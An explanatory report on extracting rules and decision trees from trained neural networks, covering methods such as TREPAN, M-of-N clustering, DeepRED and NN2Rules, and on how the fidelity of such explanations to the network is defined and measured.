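# Extracting knowledge from neural networks, and fidelity to the network as the test of an explanation

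## What it means to extract knowledge from a neural network

Knowledge extraction represents a trained neural network with a second model that people can read, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. Neural networks predict well on many problems, but a doctor or loan officer who has to act on a prediction usually cannot find out what it is based on. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, asked for a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Most of the difficulty is in meeting both requirements at once.

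In this report, the teacher is the trained network that someone wants to explain, and the student is the readable model extracted from it. A readable model can also be trained directly on the data. Craven argues for extracting one from the network when the network predicts new cases better than the readable alternatives, as happens on some problems, because people will then use the network and need to understand it.

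### Why weights do not read as reasons

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its incoming values by the connection weights, adds the products and its own constant (the bias), and puts the total through a threshold or a smooth curve that resembles one. Some units hold the input, some hold the output, and the hidden units lie in between. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed and determine which output goes with each input, so the network is a function in the mathematical sense.

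Someone who has the file has everything there is to know about the network, but the file does not help much in understanding it. By Craven's count, a typical network of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights, and current ones have millions or even trillions. Craven also points out that the effect of one input often depends on the values of the others, so no weight has a meaning on its own.

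In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer use a test problem in which a figure belongs to the target class when exactly two of its six attributes (a round head, a smile, a sword and so on) have a certain value. Adding a sword brings the figure into the class if it had one such attribute before, and removes it if it had two. The sword's effect therefore depends on the other attributes and can't be expressed as a single number. Their network solved the problem with two hidden units, and the rules they extracted express "exactly two" as "at least two but not three".

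In that case, each hidden unit had a role that could be described in a phrase, but often no unit does. Craven describes networks in which a meaningful feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across many hidden units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

### A network with three inputs

A very small teacher network is enough to define the remaining terms. Suppose a lender uses a network with three inputs, which record whether an applicant has sufficient income, a job, and debt, each as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The network outputs "approve" when income + job − debt is at least 1, and "refuse" otherwise. There are only eight possible applicants.

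| Income | Job | Debt | Income + job − debt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

Training is unlikely to produce weights as tidy as 1, 1 and −1. It might produce 3.1 for income, 2.7 for job and −2.9 for debt, with a bias of −1.4 and approval whenever the total is above zero. These numbers give the same eight outputs. Someone reading the four numbers would wrongly conclude that income counts for more than a job in the network's decisions; swapping the values of income and job never changes the output.

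A rule has conditions and a conclusion, and it covers every input that meets the conditions. An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N conditions hold. The loan network is equivalent to the rule 2-of-{income, job, not debt} → approve. Since "not debt" equals 1 − debt, the number of conditions that hold is income + job + 1 − debt. This is always one more than the network's sum, so the sum reaches 1 exactly when the count reaches 2.

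Alexander and Mozer call these n-of-m rules and note that they fall between "or" (one condition is enough) and "and" (all must hold). They also give a general recipe for encoding such a rule in a unit with 0-or-1 inputs. Each plain condition gets a weight p, each negated condition gets −p, every other input gets zero, and the bias is p times (0.5 + the number of negated conditions − M). With p = 1, the loan rule has weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. This is equivalent to the network above, since a whole number exceeds 0.5 exactly when it is at least 1.

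People who prefer plain "and" rules can have the same function in three of them:

- income and job → approve
- income and not debt → approve
- job and not debt → approve

A decision tree is another way to write it. A tree is a series of questions in which each answer selects the next question, until a branch ends in a decision. Here the first question could be about income. If the applicant has an income, the next question is about debt, and if there is debt, the next is about the job. If the applicant has no income, the next question is about the job, and if there is one, the next is about debt. That tree has five questions, and each path through it is a separate "and" rule.

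All these students give the teacher's output on all eight inputs, but they differ in compactness, which is how short the description is. Researchers measure compactness by counting rules, conditions or tree nodes, and use it as a stand-in for how easily people understand the description. The difference is small here but grows quickly. A single 5-of-10 rule is equivalent to 252 "and" rules with five conditions each.

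### Sound rules and complete sets of rules

The first of the three rules, income and job → approve, covers two applicants, one with debt and one without, and the network's output is "approve" for both. The rule is therefore sound, which means that the network gives the rule's conclusion on every input the rule covers. Soundness can be checked without going through all the inputs. For a network with one output unit, Craven's procedure fixes the features that the rule mentions and gives the others their least favourable values. With income and job at 1, the sum is at least 1 even with debt, which is enough for approval. Without the condition "job", the worst case is an applicant with income, no job and some debt. The sum is then 0, so the shortened rule is false. A sound rule is as general as it can be if removing any one condition makes it false, and all three rules above have this property.

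The first rule accounts for only two of the four approved applicants. Someone who knew only this rule would believe nothing false about the network but couldn't explain why it approved an applicant with an income, no job and no debt. A set of extracted rules is complete if every output of the teacher falls under at least one of them. The three rules together are complete for approvals. Covering the refusals requires either a default (refuse whenever no rule fires) or a second set of rules, which for this network is 2-of-{no income, no job, debt} → refuse.

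Craven's own example is a unit with five inputs, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. The total is at most −1 when the first input is off, so the unit can't activate without it. The fourth input has no effect because its weight is 0. The other three combine in the same way as income, job and debt in the loan network. The rule for the whole unit is therefore "the first input, and 2-of-{second, third, not fifth}", which shows that even a single unit can need one rule nested inside another.

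The explanations so far have been global, covering all the teacher's decisions, whereas a local explanation covers only one. For the applicant with an income, no job and no debt, the local explanation is "income and not debt". For the applicant with an income, a job and no debt, any of the three rules explains the decision, so one decision can have several sound explanations that mention different facts. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, concede that a very large set of rules may be no easier to understand than a large network. But they still see an advantage in using rules to explain individual decisions, because rules leave a trace of the steps that led to the outcome.

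### From expert systems to neurosymbolic AI

People wanted such traces before the present generation of networks. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN, worked from explicit rules and could show which ones led to a diagnosis. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, wanted to get similar explanations from a network. His system, MACIE, used the weights of a trained network, a matrix of integers, as its knowledge base. It justified its conclusions with if-then rules, although the knowledge base contained none, which Gallant found amusing. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Gallant's connectionist expert systems, which reached a wider readership in 1988.

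Gallant's demonstration used a factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons, with eight unreliable readings and nine possible diagnoses. The trained network could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, if the other readings fitted the pattern. Gallant thought a rule written by hand would tend to miss such a fault. MACIE also reasoned from incomplete information, using much the same worst-case check as above. In one small worked example, a diagnosis is 7 points ahead of a rival and the two missing readings can shift the gap by at most 2, so the system can rule out the rival without those readings.

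Many more methods appeared in the following years. Towell and Shavlik wrote rough expert rules into a network, trained it on examples and extracted the refined rules. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) built a decision tree from a network's outputs on chosen inputs. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified the existing methods under the scheme the field still uses. Weight-based ("decompositional") extraction obtains rules for the separate units inside the network and then combines them. Query-based ("pedagogical") extraction treats the network as opaque and relates inputs directly to outputs. "Eclectic" methods mix the two. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews et al., 1998) added a class for methods that fit none of these, chiefly those that extract finite automata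 (machines that move between a limited number of states) from networks that process sequences.

The survey also set four criteria for the quality of extracted rules. In Zhou's wording they come to this:

- fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same classification
- accuracy, the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly
- consistency, which holds if rules extracted after different training runs classify the test examples alike
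- comprehensibility, measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each

A rule can be as accurate as a network without being faithful to it. Alexander and Mozer extracted a rule that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from voting records. On members left out of the training data, the network was right 95.7 percent of the time and the rule 95.9 percent. Alexander and Mozer took near-identical figures of this kind as a sign that their rules capture a significant part of what the networks compute. That may well be true, but the figures do not establish it, because the network and the rule could be wrong about different members. The network errs on 4.3 percent of members and the rule on 4.1 percent, so the two could disagree on as many as 8.4 percent.

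As networks grew, explaining them received much less attention. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano date the return of interest to the mid-2010s, when the European Union adopted its data protection regulation and the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI. They found 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that combine deep networks with rules, logic or other symbolic descriptions. Only 79 of these extract such a description from a trained network, while 71 put symbolic knowledge into the network during training and 123 build systems that are hybrid from the start. Since 2020 the last two groups have been growing while extraction has levelled off, although rules and trees remain the most common form of explanation across all 273 studies.

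Much of the renewed interest comes from neurosymbolic AI, which aims to combine learning in neural networks with reasoning in logic. Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, describe a cycle in which researchers translate background knowledge into a network, train it, run it, and extract knowledge from it again. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare the last step to a decompiler, a tool that recovers readable source code from a compiled program. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, propose repeating the extraction during learning and putting the results back into the network while compressing it. In such a loop, a wrong description misleads its reader and also shapes the next version of the network.

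d'Avila Garcez and Lamb claim that without high fidelity even an explanation that looks perfectly good probably does not explain the network at all. They would therefore have every method of explanation measure its fidelity, and they complain that many recent methods have given this up.

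## How rules are extracted from a trained network

The loan network has only eight possible inputs, so anyone can write down all eight outputs and look for a short rule that fits them. A network with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible combinations, and continuous inputs cannot be listed completely. Extraction methods for such networks therefore either query the network on a selection of inputs or work from its weights.

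### Growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik treat extraction as learning from examples that the network labels. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree in roughly the same way as C4.5, a widely used program that learns trees from data. In C4.5, every question splits the training examples into smaller groups, so the questions near the bottom of the tree are based on very few cases. TREPAN avoids this problem because the network can label as many new inputs as the algorithm needs.

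Craven and Shavlik call the component that produces the labels the oracle. A query can be a complete input or only a list of constraints, such as "has an income". Given constraints, the oracle fills in the other features at random and runs the network on the result. It draws each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data, using counts for discrete features and a smoothed curve for continuous ones. This preserves how common each value is but ignores which values occur together. If almost everyone in the lender's records who has a job also has an income, the oracle will still produce many applicants with a job and no income. The tree then has to fit the network's behaviour on these unlikely applicants as well as on realistic ones.

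TREPAN starts from a single leaf and turns one leaf at a time into a question. It always picks the leaf n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that end up at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which the tree and the network agree. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive at this leaf and get a different label from the network's. A leaf that receives 40 percent of inputs and is 90 percent faithful scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10 percent and is 50 percent faithful scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. The scores of all the leaves add up to the share of inputs on which the whole tree disagrees with the network. Starting with the worst leaf therefore makes sense if the tree has to stay small.

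TREPAN's questions can be M-of-N conditions. Like C4.5, it rates candidate questions by gain ratio, which is the amount the answer reduces uncertainty about the network's output, divided by the uncertainty of the answer itself. The search starts from the best single condition and adds one condition at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one.

In the loan network, if all eight applicants are equally common, the question "income?" scores 0.19. Adding "job" gives either 1-of-{income, job} or 2-of-{income, job}, and both score 0.38. From either, one more move leads to 2-of-{income, job, not debt}, which scores 1 because its answer determines the network's output. The tree therefore needs only this one question, whereas the tree with ordinary questions needed five. On larger problems the search can miss the best question because it only moves to a better neighbour.

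In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing a question. These inputs must satisfy the earlier questions on the path, so the oracle treats those questions as constraints. Craven and Shavlik do not allow a feature to appear in several "or"-like questions on the same path, because the oracle might then have to solve a hard logic problem to find even one input that satisfies them all.

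TREPAN leaves a leaf unsplit if nearly all the inputs that reach it get the same output from the network. It keeps making queries until it is 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of them do, though both figures are adjustable. By a binomial calculation, 59 matching outputs in a row are enough. TREPAN also limits the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 questions. They concede that on some problems it can take a very large tree to describe a network faithfully.

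TREPAN was tested on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The networks had at most one layer of hidden units. All percentages in the table are for examples outside the training data, and tree size is the average number of questions.

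| Data set | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 | Accuracy of TREPAN | Fidelity of TREPAN | Size of C4.5 tree | Size of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

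The trees that TREPAN extracts predict better than the trees that C4.5 learned from the data, although for promoters the difference could be due to chance. They also have fewer questions on every problem, but counting questions somewhat understates their size, because a single M-of-N question contains several conditions. TREPAN's trees have slightly more conditions than C4.5's for heart disease and voting, and about twice as many for promoters (23.8 against 11.2). They have fewer conditions only for protein coding (36 against 155).

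The promoter result is also odd because the tree gives the true answer more often (for 87.6 percent of the examples) than it gives the network's answer (85.7 percent).

TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any number of layers and with models that are not neural networks. Craven later applied it to ensembles of networks, a network that predicts exchange rates, and one that controls elevators.

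The stopping test can't provide certainty about any particular input, because it concerns only shares of randomly generated inputs. Suppose the network gives the opposite output on one in 10,000 of the inputs that reach a leaf. About nine times out of ten, a thousand random queries would find none of these exceptions, and the leaf would look uniform.

In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav also used queries to extract a finite automaton from a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. Their procedure collects the network's outputs on chosen strings, builds an automaton that fits them, and then looks for a string on which the automaton and the network differ. Such a counterexample reveals a missing state or a wrong transition, so the procedure revises the automaton and looks again. For a network that accepts strings with an even number of a's,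 a few short strings are enough to find the correct two-state automaton. But there are infinitely many strings, and the search for counterexamples has to rely on an approximation of the network, so failing to find one does not prove that the two are equivalent.

### Grouping similar weights

Someone who can see a network's weights can work out what switches a single unit on. Several early methods did this by searching for combinations of inputs that are enough to switch the unit on, and wrote each combination as an "and" rule. Craven and Shavlik say the resulting rule sets are typically far too complex to understand. For example, a unit that switches on when at least 5 of 10 inputs are on needs 252 "and" rules, one for each set of 5 inputs.

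Towell and Shavlik got around this by looking for inputs with similar weights. If several inputs have the same weight, it makes no difference which of them are on, only how many. Take the loan network with its untidy weights of 3.1 for income, 2.7 for job and −2.9 for debt, and a bias of −1.4. In terms of "not debt", the last weight becomes 2.9 and the bias −4.3. Suppose there are two further inputs with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, recording whether the applicant has a telephone and lives in town. The M-of-N method then goes through four steps:

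1. Sort the weights into clusters. Here 3.1, 2.7 and 2.9 form one cluster, and 0.3 and 0.2 another.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its cluster, which gives 2.9 and 0.25.
3. Drop clusters that can't affect the result. With one of the three main conditions met, the total is −1.4, and with two it is 1.5. Telephone and town together add at most 0.5, which is never enough to take the total across zero.
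4. Read off the rule. The unit is on if 2.9 times the number of conditions met exceeds 4.3, which requires at least two. The rule is 2-of-{income, job, not debt}.

In this example the rule is exactly right, but averaging can introduce errors. Suppose the weights are 3, 2.5 and 2.5 and the bias is −2.8. The first input alone is then enough to switch the unit on. After averaging, all three weights are about 2.67 and no single input is enough, so the extracted rule is wrong for one of the eight possible input combinations. The original weights look similar, and the error can't be seen from the rule itself, so fidelity has to be checked afterwards, as with TREPAN.

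Another difficulty is that the method produces a rule for each unit, so the rules for the output mention hidden units, which have no obvious meaning. Towell and Shavlik build their networks from expert rules, so each hidden unit initially stands for a concept in those rules. However, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) point out in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* that such knowledge is not guaranteed to survive training. A unit's function could change during training while its label stays the same.

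The M-of-N method also works better if the network is trained to suit it. Craven combined the method with soft weight-sharing, which pulls weights towards a few common values during training. This makes the clusters of weights tighter, so averaging the weights in each cluster does less harm, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

### Rules that come with a proof

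Being certain how a network will treat untested inputs requires reasoning from its structure. In 1995, Thrun found a general way to check a proposed rule against a network, but Craven and Shavlik note that he had no procedure for finding a concise set of rules worth checking.

*Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 1998) combined the search with the proof by ordering the inputs. For the loan network, the order depends on three favourable facts: income, job and no debt. One applicant ranks above another if they have every favourable fact the other has and at least one more. The order is partial because someone with just an income ranks neither above nor below someone with just a job.

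If the network approves an applicant, it must also approve everyone who ranks above them, and if it refuses one, it must refuse everyone below. Extraction therefore only has to test the applicants at the border, which are the three with exactly two favourable facts, whom the network approves, and the three with exactly one, whom it refuses. The outputs for the other two applicants follow from these. Each of the lowest-ranking approved applicants also translates directly into one "and" rule, and D'Avila Garcez and colleagues give further rules for simplifying the result.

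The ordering saves more work on larger problems, but not always enough. For a network that computes a 5-of-10 rule, the border contains 462 of the 1,024 inputs, 252 with five conditions met and 210 with four.

This method requires each input to always push the output in the same direction, whatever the values of the other inputs. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues call networks in which the ordering works "regular", and show that their algorithm is sound and complete for these networks.

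Many networks are not regular. In the network that recognises figures with exactly two of six attributes, having a sword can raise or lower the output. The network combines two simpler conditions, "at least two" and "at least three", and a sword affects each of these in only one direction. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues found that irregular networks contain regular parts. They apply the method to each part and then combine the rules. The combined rules are still sound but no longer complete.

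Extracted rules can miss cases in which hidden units are only partly active. Suppose the output unit is on when the activities of two hidden units add up to more than 1, and the rules describe hidden units only when they are clearly on, say above 0.8, or clearly off. If both hidden units are at 0.6, the output is on, but no rule covers the case.

In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks: A sound approach*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) prove that their extraction method is sound. The method also captures nonmonotonic rules, whose conclusions can be overturned by further information. They report very high fidelity on textbook examples and real-world problems.

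If every approval rule has been proved sound and the default is refusal, the rules can disagree with the network only by refusing an input that the network approves. A measured fidelity of 97 percent would then mean that, for 3 percent of the tested inputs, the network approves and the rules refuse.

### Working backwards through hidden layers

Most of these weight-based methods assume a single hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends one of them, CRED, to deeper networks. It runs the training examples through the network and records the activity of every hidden unit. It then uses C4.5 to learn a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the last hidden layer. One path through this tree might be "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, then class A".

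DeepRED then learns a separate decision tree for each condition in such a rule. For example, it learns a tree that predicts whether unit 2 is above 0.5 from the activity of the layer below. It repeats this for each layer down to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules for one layer into those for the next, deleting repeated conditions and combinations that can't occur, until the rules relate the inputs directly to the outputs.

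Parity best shows how hidden layers help with rule extraction. The output is 1 if an odd number of the eight inputs are 1. Tree learners are bad at this because no single input gives any information about the output. Zilke and colleagues built a network by hand that computes parity in stages. As a query-based baseline, they trained the tree learner C4.5 on the network's outputs for the training examples, and it never did better than guessing on new inputs. From 150 examples, about 59 percent of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that match the network perfectly.

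A method that builds a tree for each hidden unit can learn parity from a few examples when the network first computes the parity of small groups of inputs. Four inputs have 16 possible combinations of values, but if the network groups them into two pairs, four examples are enough, provided they include all four combinations for each pair. Those examples then cover every case that matters to each hidden unit. TREPAN uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it has no access to these intermediate results.

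The rules are not much use to a reader, though, because parity of eight inputs takes 128 "and" rules with eight conditions each, and no correct set of such rules is shorter.

On other problems the hidden layers were less helpful. For a network trained on an artificial problem that suits decision trees, the baseline gave more faithful and more compact results than DeepRED. Zilke and colleagues could only suggest that the network's inner structure somehow interferes with their algorithm. Of 141 runs on five networks, 65 ended early because they exceeded the limit of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. Most of these ran out of memory while merging rules.

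DeepRED looks inside the network but, unlike the ordering method, is not sound. It learns every tree from recorded examples, so a tree can be wrong about activity patterns that the examples didn't produce, and substitution then carries the mistake into the final rules. ECLAIRE, which Zarlenga and colleagues published in 2021, uses fewer steps. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's output, then expresses their conditions in terms of the inputs without passing through the layers in between. These steps also rely on examples, so ECLAIRE's rules need the same check against the network.

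### Splitting the network into linear pieces

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) reaches 100 percent fidelity by extracting rules without using examples. The method relies on a property of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common type of hidden unit today. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. Within a region of inputs where the unit stays on, or stays off, its output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs.

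Lal and Mithal's own example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each possible value has its own 0-or-1 input. The first hidden unit computes

4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5

and outputs the result if it is positive. As every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, this simplifies to 3·red + medium + big − 3. For yellow tomatoes the sum is negative, so the unit's output is 0. For red ones it is 1 if the tomato is medium or big, and 0 if it is small. The second hidden unit has different weights but turns out to behave in the same way. The output unit subtracts 1 from the total of the two, and the network classes the tomato as ripe if the result is at least 0. For a medium or big red tomato the result is 1, and for any other it is −1. The network is thus equivalent to two rules, "red and medium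 → ripe" and "red and big → ripe", with "not ripe" as the default.

NN2Rules does the same for larger networks. For each unit in the first layer, it finds all the combinations of feature values that switch the unit on or off. Within each combination, the units of the second layer are again weighted sums of the inputs, so the procedure can split them in the same way, continuing layer by layer to the output. The final list of rules is sound and complete by construction. This guarantee covers ReLU networks whose inputs are all categorical. Numbers such as age first have to be put into bins, and the method can handle hidden units with a smooth S-shaped curve only by treating them as on or off.

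Lal and Mithal tested this on four data sets, using small networks with hidden layers of six and three units. They also made a shorter list of only the rules that apply to at least one training example. The counts are for rules with a positive conclusion, such as "accept the car".

| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
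| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

When the number of possible inputs is finite, a table of all the network's outputs has perfect fidelity, so a set of rules with perfect fidelity is an improvement only if it has fewer entries than the table. For the nursery data, 280 rules replace a table of 12,960 entries. For the income data, the full list has 12,802 rules, which is too many for anyone to read and about seven times the number of distinct positive cases in the training data (1,793).

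Some of this length comes from the method. To combine rules quickly, NN2Rules makes each rule specify the features in a fixed order, beginning with the first. A condition on the third feature alone therefore becomes several rules that also fix the first and second. Lal and Mithal acknowledge this and leave a better ordering to future work.

The short lists look like a good compromise until one considers the cases in which the network is wrong. On the nursery data, the short list agrees with the network on 98.5 percent of test examples but on only 53.1 percent of those that the network gets wrong. For the cars data the figures are 94.5 and 53.8 percent. A decision tree trained on the network's outputs for the training data did worse still on the cars, with 95.1 percent overall and 38.5 percent on the errors. (Lal and Mithal label this tree TREPAN, but it is a simplified version that generates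 no inputs of its own.)

Lal and Mithal argue that networks make mistakes where training data are scarce or noisy, so a method that depends on those data is unlikely to reproduce the mistakes. These cases matter most for debugging a network. The full list reproduces all of them, which makes it more useful for looking up a particular decision than for reading from start to finish.

### When a network encodes a set of rules

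All these methods assume that it is clear what a statement such as "the applicant has a job" corresponds to in the network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025) make this assumption explicit in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*. Their framework defines when a network encodes a set of rules, and it applies to many types of network and logic.

In logic, an interpretation assigns true or false to every basic statement, and a model of a set of rules is an interpretation that makes all the rules true. ("Model" has a different meaning in machine learning.) The loan network involves four basic statements: income, job, debt and approve. Each can be true or false, so there are 16 interpretations.

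Comparing a network with rules requires three choices. The first is how to map the network's states to interpretations, for instance by letting each unit stand for one statement. The second is which states to count. These are the input-output pairs for an ordinary layered network, and the states that the network settles into or keeps returning to if it is recurrent. The third is how to combine the interpretations from different states, usually by collecting them all or by taking what they have in common.

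The loan network has eight input-output pairs and therefore represents eight of the 16 interpretations. Odense and d'Avila Garcez call a network a neural model of a set of rules if it represents at least one interpretation and every interpretation it represents is a model of the rules. The three "and" rules for approval exclude the four interpretations in which at least two conditions hold but approval is false. The other 12 are models of the rules and include all eight that the network represents, so the network is a neural model of the rules.

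A network is a semantic encoding of a set of rules if it is a neural model of them and everything that holds in all its interpretations follows from them. The approval rules fail the second condition. In all eight of the network's interpretations, an applicant with no income and no job is not approved, but this does not follow from rules that cover only approvals. Adding the rule for refusals excludes another four interpretations. The remaining eight are exactly the network's, so the network is a semantic encoding of the enlarged set of rules. Being a neural model corresponds closely to soundness, and the second condition corresponds to completeness.

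The framework also covers networks that never settle into a single state. In one of Odense and d'Avila Garcez's examples, two units, A and B, end up switching on and off together forever, whatever state they start in. The two states in this cycle represent "both true" and "both false", which together are the models of the rule "A if and only if B". Keeping only what the two states have in common would leave nothing, because they disagree on both A and B.

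The map from states to interpretations has to preserve some structure. Without limits on the map, a network with a single stable state could encode any set of rules, if one simply declared that the state represents the models of those rules. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this to John Searle's argument that, under a suitable description, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar. They say that no one has yet found a general set of conditions for the map.

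How someone interprets a network's units matters mainly when the extracted rules mention hidden units. The data determine what the inputs and outputs stand for (the input "debt", for example, records debt), but the person who extracts the rules decides what each hidden unit stands for. Rules that mention only inputs and outputs, like those from TREPAN or NN2Rules, do not depend on that choice.

For some types of network, researchers have proved that every network of that type can be translated into a formula of a particular logic and back. d'Avila Garcez and Odense mention such results for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The logic in that case is first-order logic with an added way of expressing "most". However, a proof that the translation exists doesn't necessarily provide a practical way to carry it out, and it doesn't guarantee that the resulting formula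 will be short.

They also define fidelity within the framework, as a score between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 exactly when the network is a neural model of the rules. By this definition, the rule "income and job → approve" has perfect fidelity to the loan network, although it covers only two of the eight applicants. If fidelity is instead measured by how often the rule's output matches the network's, as Craven and Shavlik measure it for TREPAN, the same rule with refusal as the default scores 75 percent.

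## How fidelity is defined and measured

Researchers usually define fidelity by how often the student's output differs from the teacher's:

fidelity = 1 − P(student's output ≠ teacher's output)

Here P is the probability for an input drawn at random from a stated set. To estimate it, researchers run both models on a sample from that set and calculate the share of matches. The test doesn't use the true answers, so it works on unlabelled inputs. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition, in which any measure of performance can replace the share of matches, so "fidelity" can mean different things in different studies. Even a plain share of matches is hard to interpret without further information.

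### The choice of inputs

Suppose a student for the loan network approves everyone with an income and refuses everyone else. It disagrees with the network about two of the eight possible kinds of applicant. The network approves applicants who have a job but no income and no debt, and it refuses those who have an income and debt but no job. If all eight kinds are equally common, the student's fidelity is 75 percent.

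If everyone in the lender's records has either both an income and a job or neither, the two problem cases never occur and the same student's fidelity is 100 percent. If income and job differ for 10 percent of applicants, and those applicants are spread evenly over the four possible combinations, its fidelity is 95 percent.

Two other simple rules get the same scores. Each rule in the table refuses everyone it doesn't approve, and the last two columns count disagreements among the eight possible applicants.

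| Rule for approval | Fidelity on all eight applicants | Fidelity if income and job coincide | Rule approves, network refuses | Rule refuses, network approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 75% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| income and job | 75% | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| income or job | 75% | 100% | 2 | 0 |

These rules and the network all make the same decision for every applicant in the lender's records. But if someone applies with a job and no income or debt, the network and the third rule approve the application, while the first two rules refuse it.

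The right test inputs depend on what the student is for. A sample of recent applicants is a sensible choice if the student will be used to predict how the network will treat next month's applicants. If it will be used to find out what the network would do in a new market, the test has to include combinations that are rare in the lender's records. Craven and Shavlik grew TREPAN's trees on artificial inputs and measured their fidelity on real examples.

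Stan and colleagues include the choice of data distribution in their definition of extraction, which requires the student to approximate the network "on a target distribution". They also warn that rules may need extracting again when the data shift. Even if the network hasn't changed, the old fidelity figure only describes how closely the rules matched it on the earlier data.

### The direction of the errors

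With refusal as the default, the sound rule "income and job → approve" errs only by refusing applicants whom the network would approve, so someone who relied on it might never apply. The rule "income or job → approve" errs only by approving applicants whom the network would refuse. Someone with a job and a debt but no income might rely on this rule, apply for a loan, and be refused.

A table of the four combinations of outputs (both approve, both refuse, and the two kinds of disagreement) contains this information. A shorter summary is the mean signed error, which Balagopalan and colleagues use alongside the share of matches. It is the average of 1 for each wrong approval, −1 for each wrong refusal and 0 for each match. The three rules in the table score 0, −0.25 and 0.25. The first scores 0 because its two errors cancel out, so the signed error can't replace the share of matches.

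### Agreement that comes from the base rate

If a network refuses 95 percent of applicants, a student model that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 95 percent but doesn't explain any of the approvals. In an extreme case, Balagopalan and colleagues trained a network to predict who passes the bar exam while keeping predicted pass rates nearly equal across racial groups. Over 99 percent of its predictions were passes, so the rule "everyone passes" would have had a fidelity of over 99 percent.

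Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the share of cases in which the two models would match if their outputs were independent and each kept its usual proportion of approvals and refusals. Kappa is 1 when the models always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

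For the student that refuses everyone, the expected and observed agreement are both 95 percent, so kappa is 0. Another student might refuse 95 percent of applicants, as the network does, and agree with the network on 97 percent. Its expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5 percent, so its kappa is 6.5/9.5, or about 0.68. The plain fidelities of the two students differ by only two points, although the second finds 70 percent of the network's approvals and the first finds none.

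Kappa is 0.5 for all three loan rules in the table, so it doesn't show the direction of the errors. It is also undefined when both models give the same single output for every input, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Balagopalan and colleagues ran into this when they restricted the bar exam data to features that carry no information about race. All the models then predicted the same outcome for everybody, and the explanations matched the networks perfectly but were trivial.

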